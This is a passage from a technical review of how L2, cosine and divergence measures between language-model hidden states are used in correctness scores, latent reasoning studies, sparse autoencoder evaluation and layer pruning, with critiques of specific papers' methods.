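The first is the movement between neighbouring tokens at one layer, and the second is the change that one layer makes at one token. For each token, a softmax over the layer changes gives every layer a weight, and the score is the weighted movement between tokens, averaged over the response:

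$$\mathrm{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_{t,\ell}\,\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell], \qquad w_{t,\ell} = \frac{e^{\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell]/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,k]/\tau}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which they set to 1. In practice the softmax nearly always puts almost all the weight on a single layer. If three layers change the state by 5, 20 and 30, the third gets a weight of 0.99995. In four of the five reasoning models they tested, using only the layer with the largest change gave practically the same results as any temperature up to 10. In the fifth, SmolLM3-3B, a temperature of 10 lowered the score's accuracy on one benchmark from 0.72 to 0.44. L2 distance has no natural scale, so the same temperature can have very different effects in different models.

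Furuya and Tanimura used AUROC to measure how well the score ranks correct responses above incorrect ones. They also tried simpler scores that average the L2 distance or cosine similarity between neighbouring tokens' states, weighting all layers equally. The table gives the results on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the easier GSM8K. The last two models are not reasoning models.

| Model | MATH-500: StALT | L2 | Cosine | GSM8K: StALT | L2 | Cosine |
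|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

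Furuya and Tanimura describe the cosine scores as much weaker on the Qwen3 models, often below chance. They conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement, not its direction. On the last two models, cosine did better than StALT. A cosine score based on the change between layers did better still on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at 0.77 on MATH-500 and 0.80 on GSM8K.

#### Why a score below chance can be informative

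An AUROC of 0.17 is as informative as one of 0.83, because reversing the sign of the score turns one into the other. Cosine similarity falls as movement grows, while L2 distance rises, so if correct responses involve more movement, L2 will have an AUROC above 0.5 and cosine similarity will have one below it, even if the two are equally good predictors.

The table fits this explanation. Reversing the cosine scores for the three Qwen3 models gives 0.81, 0.83 and 0.84 on GSM8K, compared with 0.79, 0.82 and 0.82 for L2. On MATH-500 the reversed scores are 0.67, 0.64 and 0.64, compared with 0.72, 0.69 and 0.67 for L2. The same explanation accounts for the apparent advantage of cosine on the last two models, where the L2 scores are below 0.5 and correct responses therefore involve less movement by either measure.

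The paper describes replacing L2 distance with cosine similarity and doesn't mention reversing the sign, which supports this reading. Another result suggests a similar slip. Perplexity and entropy both measure a model's uncertainty, and Furuya and Tanimura intended to reverse both, yet for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K they report an AUROC of 0.22 for perplexity and 0.78 for entropy.

If the cosine scores do need reversing, L2 has at most a small advantage over cosine in the Qwen3 results, 0.03 to 0.05 on MATH-500 and none on GSM8K. StALT's larger lead on MATH-500 comes partly from its choice of layers, and the paper has no cosine version with the same weighting.

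#### Response length and changes of setting

The simplest alternative to StALT is response length, since these models' correct responses tend to be shorter. Ranking responses from shortest to longest gave an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78 for the Qwen3 models on MATH-500 and 0.82 to 0.83 on GSM8K, about the same as StALT. Furuya and Tanimura therefore grouped Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 responses by similar length. StALT still separated correct from incorrect responses within the groups, so it doesn't only measure response length, at least for that model and benchmark.

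Furuya and Tanimura also checked whether StALT rises when a model reasons more. On mathematics problems with integer answers, it was higher in Qwen3-4B than in its base model, and higher still with thinking mode on. But on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, it was highest with thinking off, although thinking greatly improved accuracy. Training Qwen3-4B on worked solutions lowered StALT while accuracy rose slightly on the same problems. The two researchers take this as a sign that the model relied more on memorised patterns. Like the deep-thinking ratio, StALT is more useful for comparing responses from one model in one setting than for comparing settings.

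### Distances between correct and incorrect responses in training

*Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used distances between hidden states to train models, and cosine appeared to do badly here too. The method starts from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes a group of responses to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. GRPO gives every token in a response the same share of credit or blame, even if an incorrect response goes wrong only near the end.

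Their method, SHEAR, gives each token its own weight in four steps:

1. Cut every response into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, starting 25 tokens apart, and collect the last-layer hidden states in each window.
2. For each window, find the distance to the most similar window in any response with the opposite result.
3. Divide the distances by the average length of the hidden states in the group.
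4. Give each token the largest value among the windows that contain it, and multiply its credit or blame by that value.

The distance between two windows is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average L2 distance that the states in one window must move to coincide with those in the other. The researchers used a faster approximation of it. SHEAR raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.6 to 51.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 24.7 to 26.2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 45.4 to 46.9 for Qwen2.5-14B.

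Chen, He and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three alternatives to the Wasserstein distance. One was the cosine distance between the windows' average states. The other two compare whole sets of states. The Chamfer distance matches each state to its nearest neighbour in the other window, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two distributions using a similarity function. The Wasserstein, Chamfer and MMD versions all beat GRPO by similar margins, while the cosine version levelled off at 0.4837, just below GRPO's 0.4884. The researchers conclude that weighting by cosine "actively hurts learning" because the average direction reflects superficial differences in wording.

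#### What the cosine result can show

The gap between the cosine version and GRPO is under half a percentage point. In the main results, GRPO's average score for the same model had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across three training runs. The results are therefore stronger evidence that cosine failed to help than that it did harm.

The test also changed two things at once, because the cosine version ignores length and replaces each window with its average. Averaging can hide a difference between windows. If one window contains the states (1, 1) and (1, −1) and another contains (1, 3) and (1, −3), both average to (1, 0), so the cosine distance is 0, but the Wasserstein distance is 2. Ignoring length can also hide a difference. If every state in one window is (1, 0) and every state in the other is (2, 0), the cosine distance is again 0, but the Wasserstein distance is 1.

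Two other distances could help show whether length or the spread of the states is responsible. An L2 distance between the averages would take account of length but not spread, while a Wasserstein distance between states scaled to length one would take account of spread but not length. Chen, He and colleagues tested neither. It is also unclear whether they took the hidden states before or after the final normalisation. If they took them after, most differences in length would already be gone, and spread would be the likelier explanation.

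The scale of the weights may matter too. All the versions divide the distance by the average length of the hidden states. This makes sense for L2 but not for cosine distance, which doesn't grow with length. If that average is 100, a Wasserstein distance of 70 becomes a weight of 0.7, but a cosine distance of 0.2 becomes 0.002. Training then makes much smaller adjustments unless the optimiser compensates. This can't be the whole explanation if the MMD version used the same division, since MMD with the chosen similarity function is also bounded.

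#### Controls for position

Chen, He and colleagues first checked whether the Wasserstein distance follows the quality of the reasoning. They cut off responses to MATH-500 problems at many points, let Qwen2.5-Math-7B finish each one 16 times, and counted how often the answer was right. Averaged by position in the response, the distance and the success rate had a rank correlation of −0.96. But both change as a response gets longer. Among points at similar positions, the correlation was only −0.055 early in the response and −0.225 late. Changes in the two measures from one point to the next within a response were more strongly correlated, at −0.42, though this included only points where the success rate changed.

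Another experiment tested whether SHEAR's improvement over GRPO comes from giving some responses more total weight than others. A version that gave every response in a group the same average weight still outperformed GRPO, though by less than the original. The position of large distances within a response therefore seems to matter more than their overall size, which is some evidence against a simple effect of length.

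### Token identity and large coordinates

Each token's hidden state starts from its embedding, and different tokens have different embeddings. A mathematical response alternates between digits, operators, line breaks and ordinary words, so a response with more equations may have more movement just because its neighbouring tokens differ more. Furuya and Tanimura leave the embedding layer out of StALT because its changes reflect which tokens appear. But later layers add to the embedding without replacing it, so later states may still differ for the same reason.

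Mudarisov and colleagues tested the influence of the current token more directly. For each passage, they compared 39 alternatives ending in the same token with 39 ending in other tokens. At the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36 per cent of the same-token alternatives were closer by cosine distance than the passage's own final state, compared with 6 per cent of the others. They then removed each state's component along the embedding of its last token. By cosine distance, the passage's own final state still tended to be closer than the alternatives from the first layer in all six models. By L2 distance, this tendency now did not appear until layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 5 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and layer 13 in Qwen2.5-7B. In those three models, the early L2 result had depended more on the current token than the cosine result had.

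Haim and McNamee found that both L2 distance and angle track differences in prediction, but all their passages ended in a full stop. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the last tokens differed, variation in the length of the hidden-state vectors contributed strongly to L2 distance but had little connection with how similar the predictions were. A test of StALT could compare correct and incorrect responses only where both contain the same two neighbouring tokens, such as an equals sign followed by a particular digit.

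A few very large coordinates could also account for much of the movement. Suppose one coordinate differs by 40 between two tokens and the others together contribute an L2 distance of 5. The total is 40.3. Doubling the others' contribution to 10 raises the total only to 41.2, so changes outside the large coordinate would hardly affect the score. StALT may be especially exposed to this because it picks the layer that changes the state most, which could be one where such a coordinate appears or disappears. Neither StALT nor SHEAR includes a test with the largest coordinates removed or standardised.

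*Beyond Scalars* (2026) makes this objection to raw L2 distance on reasoning paths and proposes measuring a movement $v$ by $\lVert W_U v\rVert$, the L2 distance it moves the logits. This reduces the influence of large coordinates that have small weights in the unembedding. But it also gives little weight to the dark components that Kuleshova and colleagues found Qwen3-8B needs in order to use information from its context, so it could miss some of the movement that matters for reasoning.

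A less drastic option is to repeat the measurement after removing the few directions with the most variance. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) does this for cosine, L2 and a distance that rescales the leading directions by their variance, and reports that L2 orders meanings differently without those directions. For StALT, a researcher could also split each squared movement between neighbouring tokens into a length term and a direction term, as in the identity above. If the length term predicted correct answers among responses with similar cosine distances, and still did so after matching tokens and removing the largest coordinates, that would be good evidence that changes in length carry information about the reasoning.

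## Do models that reason in vectors follow several paths at once?

The reasoning models in the previous section choose one token at each step and discard the other candidates. In latent reasoning, the model's next input is a continuous vector instead of a chosen token's embedding. Soft Thinking, a method by Zhang and colleagues that needs no training, averages the candidates' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

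$$\tilde e_t = \sum_k p_{t,k}\,e_k$$

In one method, if the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "multiply". Coconut, by Hao and colleagues, instead trains a model to take its own last hidden state as the next input. Supporters of both methods have claimed that one vector can represent several lines of reasoning at once, which is called superposition.

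Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) concluded in *The Illusion of Superposition?* that ordinary pretrained models reduce the mixture to a single token within the first few layers. Much of their evidence is a small divergence between lens distributions, but the divergence could also be small if the mixture survived.

### The mixed vector against the top token

They tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 64 layers, on 500 problems from MATH500 and the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They also tested Qwen2-1.5B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each mixture combined the 15 most probable tokens. Every 50 steps, they ran the model twice on the text so far, once with the mixed vector at the newest position and once with the top token's embedding there. Earlier positions were the same in both runs.

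At five evenly spaced layers (0, 16, 32, 48 and 63 in QwQ-32B), they measured the cosine similarity of the two hidden states, the KL divergence from the mixed run's lens distribution to the other run's, and the difference in entropy between these distributions. The paper shows cosine similarity and entropy difference by layer only as colour maps, without values, so the table instead uses the paper's plot of entropy for separately generated soft and ordinary reasoning.

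| Measure | Result in QwQ-32B on MATH500 | Where the runs look the same |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | at most about 0.1, highest at the first and last layers; about 0.0001 in the middle | middle layers |
| Cosine similarity | 0.996 on average over layers, steps and problems | all five layers |
| Entropy | nearly identical curves, high up to the middle layers and near zero at the end | all five layers |

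The runs are similar by every measure, but only KL divergence suggests that they converge at a particular depth, and it rises again at the end. The average cosine over the five layers is so high that the cosine can't be below about 0.98 at any of them. Entropy is a weak test because two distributions can have the same entropy and favour different tokens. No layer between 0 and 16 was probed, so the data can't show that anything happens in "the first few layers". The KL curve is also based on 500 problems according to the caption, but on five according to the appendix.

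#### How mixed the inputs were

Most inputs were nearly identical to the top token's embedding before any layer processed them, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge, and this explains the high cosine more simply than collapse does. The mixing weights in QwQ-32B had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, the same as a mixture of two tokens with weights of about 0.96 and 0.04. If the two embeddings have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between that mixture and the first embedding is 0.999. The standard deviation of the entropy was 0.34, so a minority of steps probably gave substantial weight to more than one token, but the averages don't show them.

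To address this, they repeated the test with equal weights on the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens. They report that the two runs still became nearly identical in the middle layers on both datasets, as measured by KL divergence and entropy. They don't report cosine for this control, where it would have been most useful. If the token embeddings were equally long and at right angles to each other, the input's cosine with any one of them would be 0.58 for three tokens and 0.26 for fifteen, so a rise towards 1 would have been easy to see.

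Accuracy suggests that the model did not treat the equal-weight mixtures exactly like their top tokens. With three equally weighted tokens, QwQ-32B solved 93.97 per cent of MATH500 and used 5,388 tokens on average, while ordinary decoding solved 97.08 per cent with 4,326 tokens. The probability-weighted mixtures scored between 96.47 and 96.84 per cent. Something about the equal-weight mixtures therefore harmed the reasoning instead of adding useful exploration.

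### What a small divergence leaves open

The KL profile is itself evidence that a difference survived. The two runs differ only in the vector at one position. If the hidden states at that position were identical at layer 32, every later layer would receive identical inputs and the final predictions would match exactly. But the KL divergence is larger at the last layer than in the middle, so some difference must have passed through the middle layers with almost no effect on the lens distributions.

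The earlier three-coordinate toy model, without the normalisation, shows how a second path could be hidden at one layer and change the prediction at the next. Suppose the mixed run's state is (2, 0, 1) and the top-token run's is (2, 0, 0), so both give the same prediction. If the next layer adds the third coordinate to the second, the states become (2, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0), and the KL divergence is 0.077 nats. The dark directions that Kuleshova and colleagues studied could carry a second path in this way. Generic tokens that dominate the middle-layer lens could hide one too. The paper's lens formula omits the final normalisation, which could also make the middle-layer divergences smaller.

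None of this establishes that the surviving difference was a second line of reasoning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the late rise to minor differences between logits. They did not patch the mixed position's middle-layer state into the top-token run, which would show whether that state changes later steps or the answer.

#### A preserved mixture with a one-sided prediction

An output divergence can also be small at the last layer, where no later computation remains at that position, while the hidden state holds the mixture perfectly. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, points out that if the final state is an exact weighted average of the states for tokens A and B, its logits are too. With weight $w$ on A, softmax then gives

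$$q_w(y) \propto q_A(y)^{w}\,q_B(y)^{1-w}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the predictions after A alone and B alone. This is a geometric average, and it exaggerates the majority when the two predictions are confident and opposed. Suppose A makes "red" more likely than "blue" by 20 in log-odds and B does the reverse. A mixture of 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B gives log-odds of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4, so "red" has a probability of 0.98. The JSD from A's prediction is only 0.006 nats, and the JSD from B's is 0.65, close to its maximum.

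Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found this pattern in QwQ-32B on nearly a million reasoning steps from AIME 2024 and 2025. The JSD between the predictions for the mixed vector and for the top token alone was mostly near zero, while the JSD between the predictions for the mixed vector and for the second token was often near its maximum. They concluded that the model can't process several lines of reasoning in parallel. But the example shows that a final state that preserves the mixture exactly could produce the same two results.

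For Soft Thinking, a one-sided prediction is still a serious problem, because it determines the next mixture. Backour describes the feedback with a simple formula for two tokens. Let $u = 2w - 1$, so that $u$ is 0 for an even mixture and 1 for pure A. If A and B favour their own successors by the same log-odds $L$, then

$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{L\,u_t}{2}\right)$$

When $L$ is 4, a 60 per cent share for A grows to 69, 82, 93 and 97 per cent over four steps. When $L$ is 1, the same share shrinks to 55 and then 52 per cent, while a 40 per cent share rises to 45 and then 48. The two mixtures therefore become indistinguishable. The majority share grows only when $L$ is above 2, and Backour found mostly such values in rollouts of Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. These rollouts mixed the logits exactly linearly, so the collapse came from the softmax and the feedback alone.

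#### Measuring the mixture in the hidden states

Backour also measured the mixture without projecting it to tokens. If $h(w)$ is the hidden state for a mixture with weight $w$, the recovered weight is

$$\alpha(w) = \frac{\big(h(w)-h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}$$

$\alpha(w)$ is the state's position along the line between the two pure states. A score summarises how closely $\alpha(w)$ follows $w$. It is 1 if the two are always equal and 0 if the state jumps from one end to the other at $w = 0.5$. The table gives the scores on 1,000 one-word questions, such as whether a mixture of "lava" and "fridge" is hot or cold, and the average scores for five untrained models with the same design.

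| Depth | Qwen3.5-4B | Untrained | Gemma-4-E4B-it | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 75% | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Final | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

Training makes models preserve mixtures less well, and larger models do worse still, with final scores of 0.13 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.16 for Gemma-4-31B-it. A quarter of the way through the layers, though, the mixture is distorted but not yet erased. The predictions are much more one-sided. When Backour mixed triples such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asked for the colour, the answer averaged 99.5 per cent red.

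Wu and colleagues report that the second token is lost earlier. At points where the two tokens led to different predictions, they mixed them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then compared the top ten lens tokens of the mixed run with those of each single-token run. Both paths became visible in the first two or three layers. After that, the overlap with the first token's run rose to 100 per cent and the overlap with the second's fell. Their lens includes the final normalisation, but a second path could still survive outside the top ten tokens.

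These experiments used different models and tasks, so the difference in their results may not come from the measures alone. Backour's score also ignores any movement away from the line between the two pure states. A probe trained on the hidden states could look for the second token in all directions, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that finding the token would not show that the model uses it.

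### Removing the latent steps from trained models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Coconut in a way that doesn't depend on the lens. They trained models on ProsQA, a set of puzzles that give chains of made-up categories ("every dax is a wug") and ask which of two categories something belongs to. They then removed the latent steps and checked which answer the model assigned the higher probability. For GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models fine-tuned from pretrained versions, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. GPT-2 scored 99 per cent with and without the latent steps.

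Fine-tuned models therefore barely need their latent steps for this task. This is stronger evidence against useful parallel search than a small KL divergence, because the test would detect information in any direction that affected the answer. To find out what the latent states contain, which this test doesn't show, the researchers projected the states through the unembedding and compared the probabilities of the puzzle's categories. The final answer dominated from the first step, with no sign of intermediate answers. They call this probing, but it is another use of the lens and can miss the same things.

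Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task gave different results. Over three training runs, removing the latent steps cut average accuracy from 96 to 31 per cent for two-layer models, but only from 83 to 68 per cent for eight-layer models. The projections gave the most probability to the correct next category and a substantial share to its wrong neighbours, as we would expect if the model were tracking several branches.

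A model following a single path would also need its latent steps, so the drop in accuracy from removing them doesn't show that the model follows several paths at once. These models also learned to name the category $i$ steps along the chain after $i$ latent steps. Removing the steps may therefore lead a model to name an earlier category, which would lower its accuracy even if it could work out the answer without them.

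Other training methods may do better. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that in models trained with its method, the evidence in latent steps was spread over three to four candidate solutions on average. However, *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which Coconut and a related method, CODI, gained nothing from training on several valid solutions to each problem.

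### Latent and output distances in a speech model

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AURAL*, measured both kinds of distance and checked whether the answers changed. AURAL is a method for making speech models reason in vectors before they answer. The model predicts a probability distribution over the next ten vectors, a mixture of four Gaussians that can represent different continuations. It then samples one set of vectors and continues from there.

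For each of 2,001 science, general-knowledge and reasoning questions, the researchers found the step where the weights of the four components had the highest entropy. They made four copies of the model's state at that step, drew the next vectors from a different component in each copy, and let all four runs continue to an answer. They used the same random noise in every copy so that only the choice of component differed.

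The experiment measured how far apart the inserted vectors were, using average cosine distance, and how far apart the token distributions of the states that followed were, using average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). The answer-change rate is the share of questions on which the four runs gave more than one answer.

| How the four continuations were chosen | Cosine distance | JSD | Answer changed |
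|---|---|---|---|
| One from each component | 0.312 | 0.283 | 38.7% |
| Four samples from the most likely component | 0.087 | 0.064 | 14.2% |
| Four samples from one Gaussian with the same mean and covariance | 0.108 | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Four samples from a separate model with a single Gaussian | 0.071 | 0.047 | 11.3% |

All three columns rank the methods in the same order, and their values rise with the entropy of the component weights. The cosine distance grew from 0.189 in the lowest-entropy third of questions to 0.434 in the highest-entropy third, the JSD from 0.158 to 0.407, and the answer-change rate from 21 to 56 per cent.

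This agreement is weak evidence about models like QwQ-32B. AURAL's training includes an objective that makes each hidden state predict the words of the reasoning it stands for, so the projection to tokens should miss less than in a model without such training. The two distances also compare different vectors, the inserted inputs for the cosine and the hidden states that follow for the JSD. And averages can agree even if some pairs of runs have a large cosine distance and a small JSD. Such pairs would show a difference the projection misses, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

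The answer-change rate is more direct evidence that the choice of component matters. The four runs were about as accurate as repeated samples from one component (62.2 against 62.8 per cent), so the changes aren't simply errors caused by larger disturbances. On the other 61 per cent of questions, all four runs gave the same answer, but their paths may still have differed, because many of these questions are multiple choice and quite different reasoning can lead to the same option.

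Wang, Feng and colleagues also report that on 38.9 per cent of questions, two runs were both correct and differed in JSD by more than a threshold, compared with 12.8 per cent for repeated samples from one component. Because they measure difference only by JSD, this count would exclude two correct paths that differ only in directions that barely change the unembedding's output.

The experiment shows that AURAL can predict several useful continuations from one state. But each of the four runs followed only one, and in normal use the model also samples one and discards the rest. Having several alternatives in the predicted distribution before sampling is different from carrying several lines of reasoning forward together in one vector.

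## Replacing activations or removing layers

Researchers often replace part of a model with something simpler, such as an approximate hidden state or a stack with fewer layers. They then need to know whether the replacement is close enough to the original. This can mean similar hidden states or similar predictions, and a replacement can have one without the other.

### The two errors of a sparse autoencoder

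The sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Sun and colleagues used to study dense latents, rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents or features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as mentions of New York. In the basic design, the autoencoder turns the hidden state $x$ into a list of feature activations $f$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat x$:

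$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat x = W_D\,f + b_D$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. Each column of $W_D$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The second term keeps most features inactive. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them active but makes the reconstruction worse.

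The autoencoder's L2 error is the distance between $x$ and $\hat x$. To measure its KL error, a researcher replaces $x$ with $\hat x$, runs the remaining layers, and calculates the KL divergence from the model's original output distribution to the new one.

Many studies report the increase in the model's loss instead of the KL divergence. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that comes next. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the replacement gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the first token is the correct one. The loss is the same, but the KL divergence is 1.46 nats. Some studies also measure the increase in loss relative to the increase from deleting the hidden state, which can make a poor reconstruction look good. If deleting the hidden state raises the loss from 2 to 13 and an autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to 3, the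 reported recovery is 91 per cent, even though an increase from 2 to 3 is a severe drop in quality.

### Errors of the same size with different effects

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested how well L2 error works as a proxy for KL error, using existing sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and two million tokens of text. Gurnee replaced each hidden state with either its reconstruction or a random vector at the same L2 distance from the original. The average KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstructions as with the random vectors, depending on the layer. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a random error would have to be roughly 1.5 to 2.1 times as large to produce the same KL divergence as the reconstruction.

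The damage came from the reconstruction's direction rather than its length. Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original states, but giving the original state the reconstruction's length hardly changed the output, and restoring the reconstruction's length didn't reduce its KL divergence. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the state at a single position, so errors accumulating over many tokens don't fully explain it.

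Random errors may be an unfair comparison. They spread over all directions, including those that the model barely uses. For a random error of length $\varepsilon$ in a space with $n$ coordinates, the formula for small changes gives an average KL divergence of

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G)}{n}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(G)$ is the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. If the model responds equally to half the directions and ignores the rest, an error confined to the first half has twice the KL divergence of a random one. A ratio of 4.5 would require the model to use 22 per cent of the directions. Wang and colleagues estimated that only 2 to 17 per cent matter in GPT-2 Small, so ratios like Gurnee's are not surprising for errors that lie partly in those directions.

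When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors each, many did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and others did far more. This counts against one reader's view that the post's result is a good sign. The reader argued that if the autoencoder has found the directions the model uses, small mistakes in the activations will change the output more than random noise does. Nearly every reconstruction should then do more damage than random vectors.

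Another possible explanation is that the penalty on active features leads the autoencoder to omit information that is present in nearly every hidden state. For example, representing a token's position in GPT-2 Small could alone take about 20 features. The post doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it shows that two replacements with the same L2 error can differ severalfold in their effect on the output. For autoencoders trained on the output of GPT-2's attention step, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, so it also depends on what the autoencoder reconstructs.

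### Training an autoencoder on the model's output

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders to minimise the KL error directly, with the same kind of penalty on active features. They compared these with standard autoencoders and with a third kind trained to match both the output and the hidden states at all later layers. The table shows one autoencoder of each kind for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, chosen to have similar effects on the loss.

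| Trained to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss | Hidden states at later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | closest to the original |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | much further away |
| Output and later hidden states | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | almost as close as in the first row |

The autoencoder trained on the output needs well under half as many active features as the standard one, but inserting it changes the model's hidden states more at every later layer. Braun and colleagues took this as a sign that the model may reach the same prediction through a different computation.

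For example, suppose a later layer adds the first two coordinates of the hidden state to get token A's logit. The states (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) give the same prediction, although they are at right angles and 2.83 apart, so training on the output alone doesn't favour either. Now suppose the layer ignores the second coordinate inside quotation marks. If the test text has no quotations, the KL divergence between the two states' predictions is zero throughout, but replacing one state with the other will change the prediction inside quotations in other text. A student model trained only on its teacher's outputs can differ from the teacher in a similar way.

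Two autoencoders trained on the output also learned quite different features when they started from different random initializations, whereas the other two kinds learned similar features each time. Many sets of features can therefore produce nearly the same output, so a low KL divergence doesn't show which set the original model uses.

However, a large L2 error at later layers doesn't prove that the computation is different, because some of the missing content may have no effect on the output. Braun and colleagues found one such direction, which the standard autoencoder reproduced accurately and the third kind left out. Training on the output is partly meant to leave out unimportant directions. To tell an omission from a change in computation, a researcher could restore the missing part or test the replacement on different kinds of text.

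#### A short phase of output training

Training on the output throughout is expensive, because the researcher has to run the whole language model with and without the replacement at every step. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders on the L2 error first and added KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5 and 10 per cent of a typical training run. The loss in this phase, apart from any penalty on active features, is

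$$\tfrac12\Big(\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Karvonen recalculates $\alpha$ for each batch of text so that the two terms are always the same size. A fixed weight would be hard to choose because the squared L2 error ranged from 50 to 1,000 times the KL divergence, depending on the model, layer and scaling of the hidden states.

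This reduced the increase in the language model's loss by 20 to 50 per cent. On Gemma 2 2B, it mostly did as well as training on both terms throughout, in about half the time, but it did worse when only 20 features could be active. Using KL divergence alone in the last phase was less effective than using both terms. Even a rank-two change to the autoencoder's weights gave more than half of the benefit, so part of the damage that standard autoencoders do to predictions seems easy to repair.

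Lower errors did not consistently make the features more useful. For autoencoders of the basic design, the extra phase made individual features better at detecting known concepts and made it easier to change one fact about something, such as a city's location, without changing others. But it made the features less useful for removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. Both errors measure how well the sum of the features replaces the hidden state, not whether each feature corresponds to one concept. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites a more direct test on board games, where researchers know the true features in advance.

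### Choosing which layers to remove

A layer adds a correction to the hidden state, so researchers can delete it and pass its input straight to the next layer. This makes a model smaller and faster. The difficulty is to predict which layers the model can do without. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) describes three common criteria:

- ShortGPT removes the layers with the smallest average cosine distance between the hidden state going in and the one coming out.
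- LLM-Streamline applies cosine to a run of consecutive layers, comparing the state before the run with the state after it.
- Shortened LLaMA deletes each layer in turn and measures how much the model's perplexity rises. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss.

Cosine similarity is still popular. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels layers "idle" when the hidden states before and after them have a cosine above 0.95. Whether 0.95 is high depends on the model, since even random hidden states in Qwen3-8B have an average cosine of 0.99.

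L2 distance has a different problem because it depends on the length of the hidden states. *PDTrim* (2025) reports that this length grows in Qwen2.5-7B from 14 after the first layer to 620 after the last. Turning the state by the same angle therefore moves it about 44 times as far after the last layer as after the first, so a ranking by L2 would favour removing early layers. Cosine also gave better results than L2 or dot products when the researchers removed 15 per cent of the parameters from two models.

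*SimDiff* (2026) measures both the direction and the size of the change a layer makes, and uses perplexity to choose how much weight to give each. *StructLens* (2026) compares five similarity measures and finds that the same one works best for models within a family.

### What LaCo's KL divergence measured

In *LaCo*, Yang, Cao and Zhao (2024) merge layers instead of deleting them. They subtract an earlier layer's parameters from those of each of several later layers, add the differences to the earlier layer, and discard the later layers. They accept a merge if the last-layer hidden states of the new and original models have an average cosine similarity above a threshold on a few sentences. For Llama2-7B, they used ten sentences and a threshold of 0.65.

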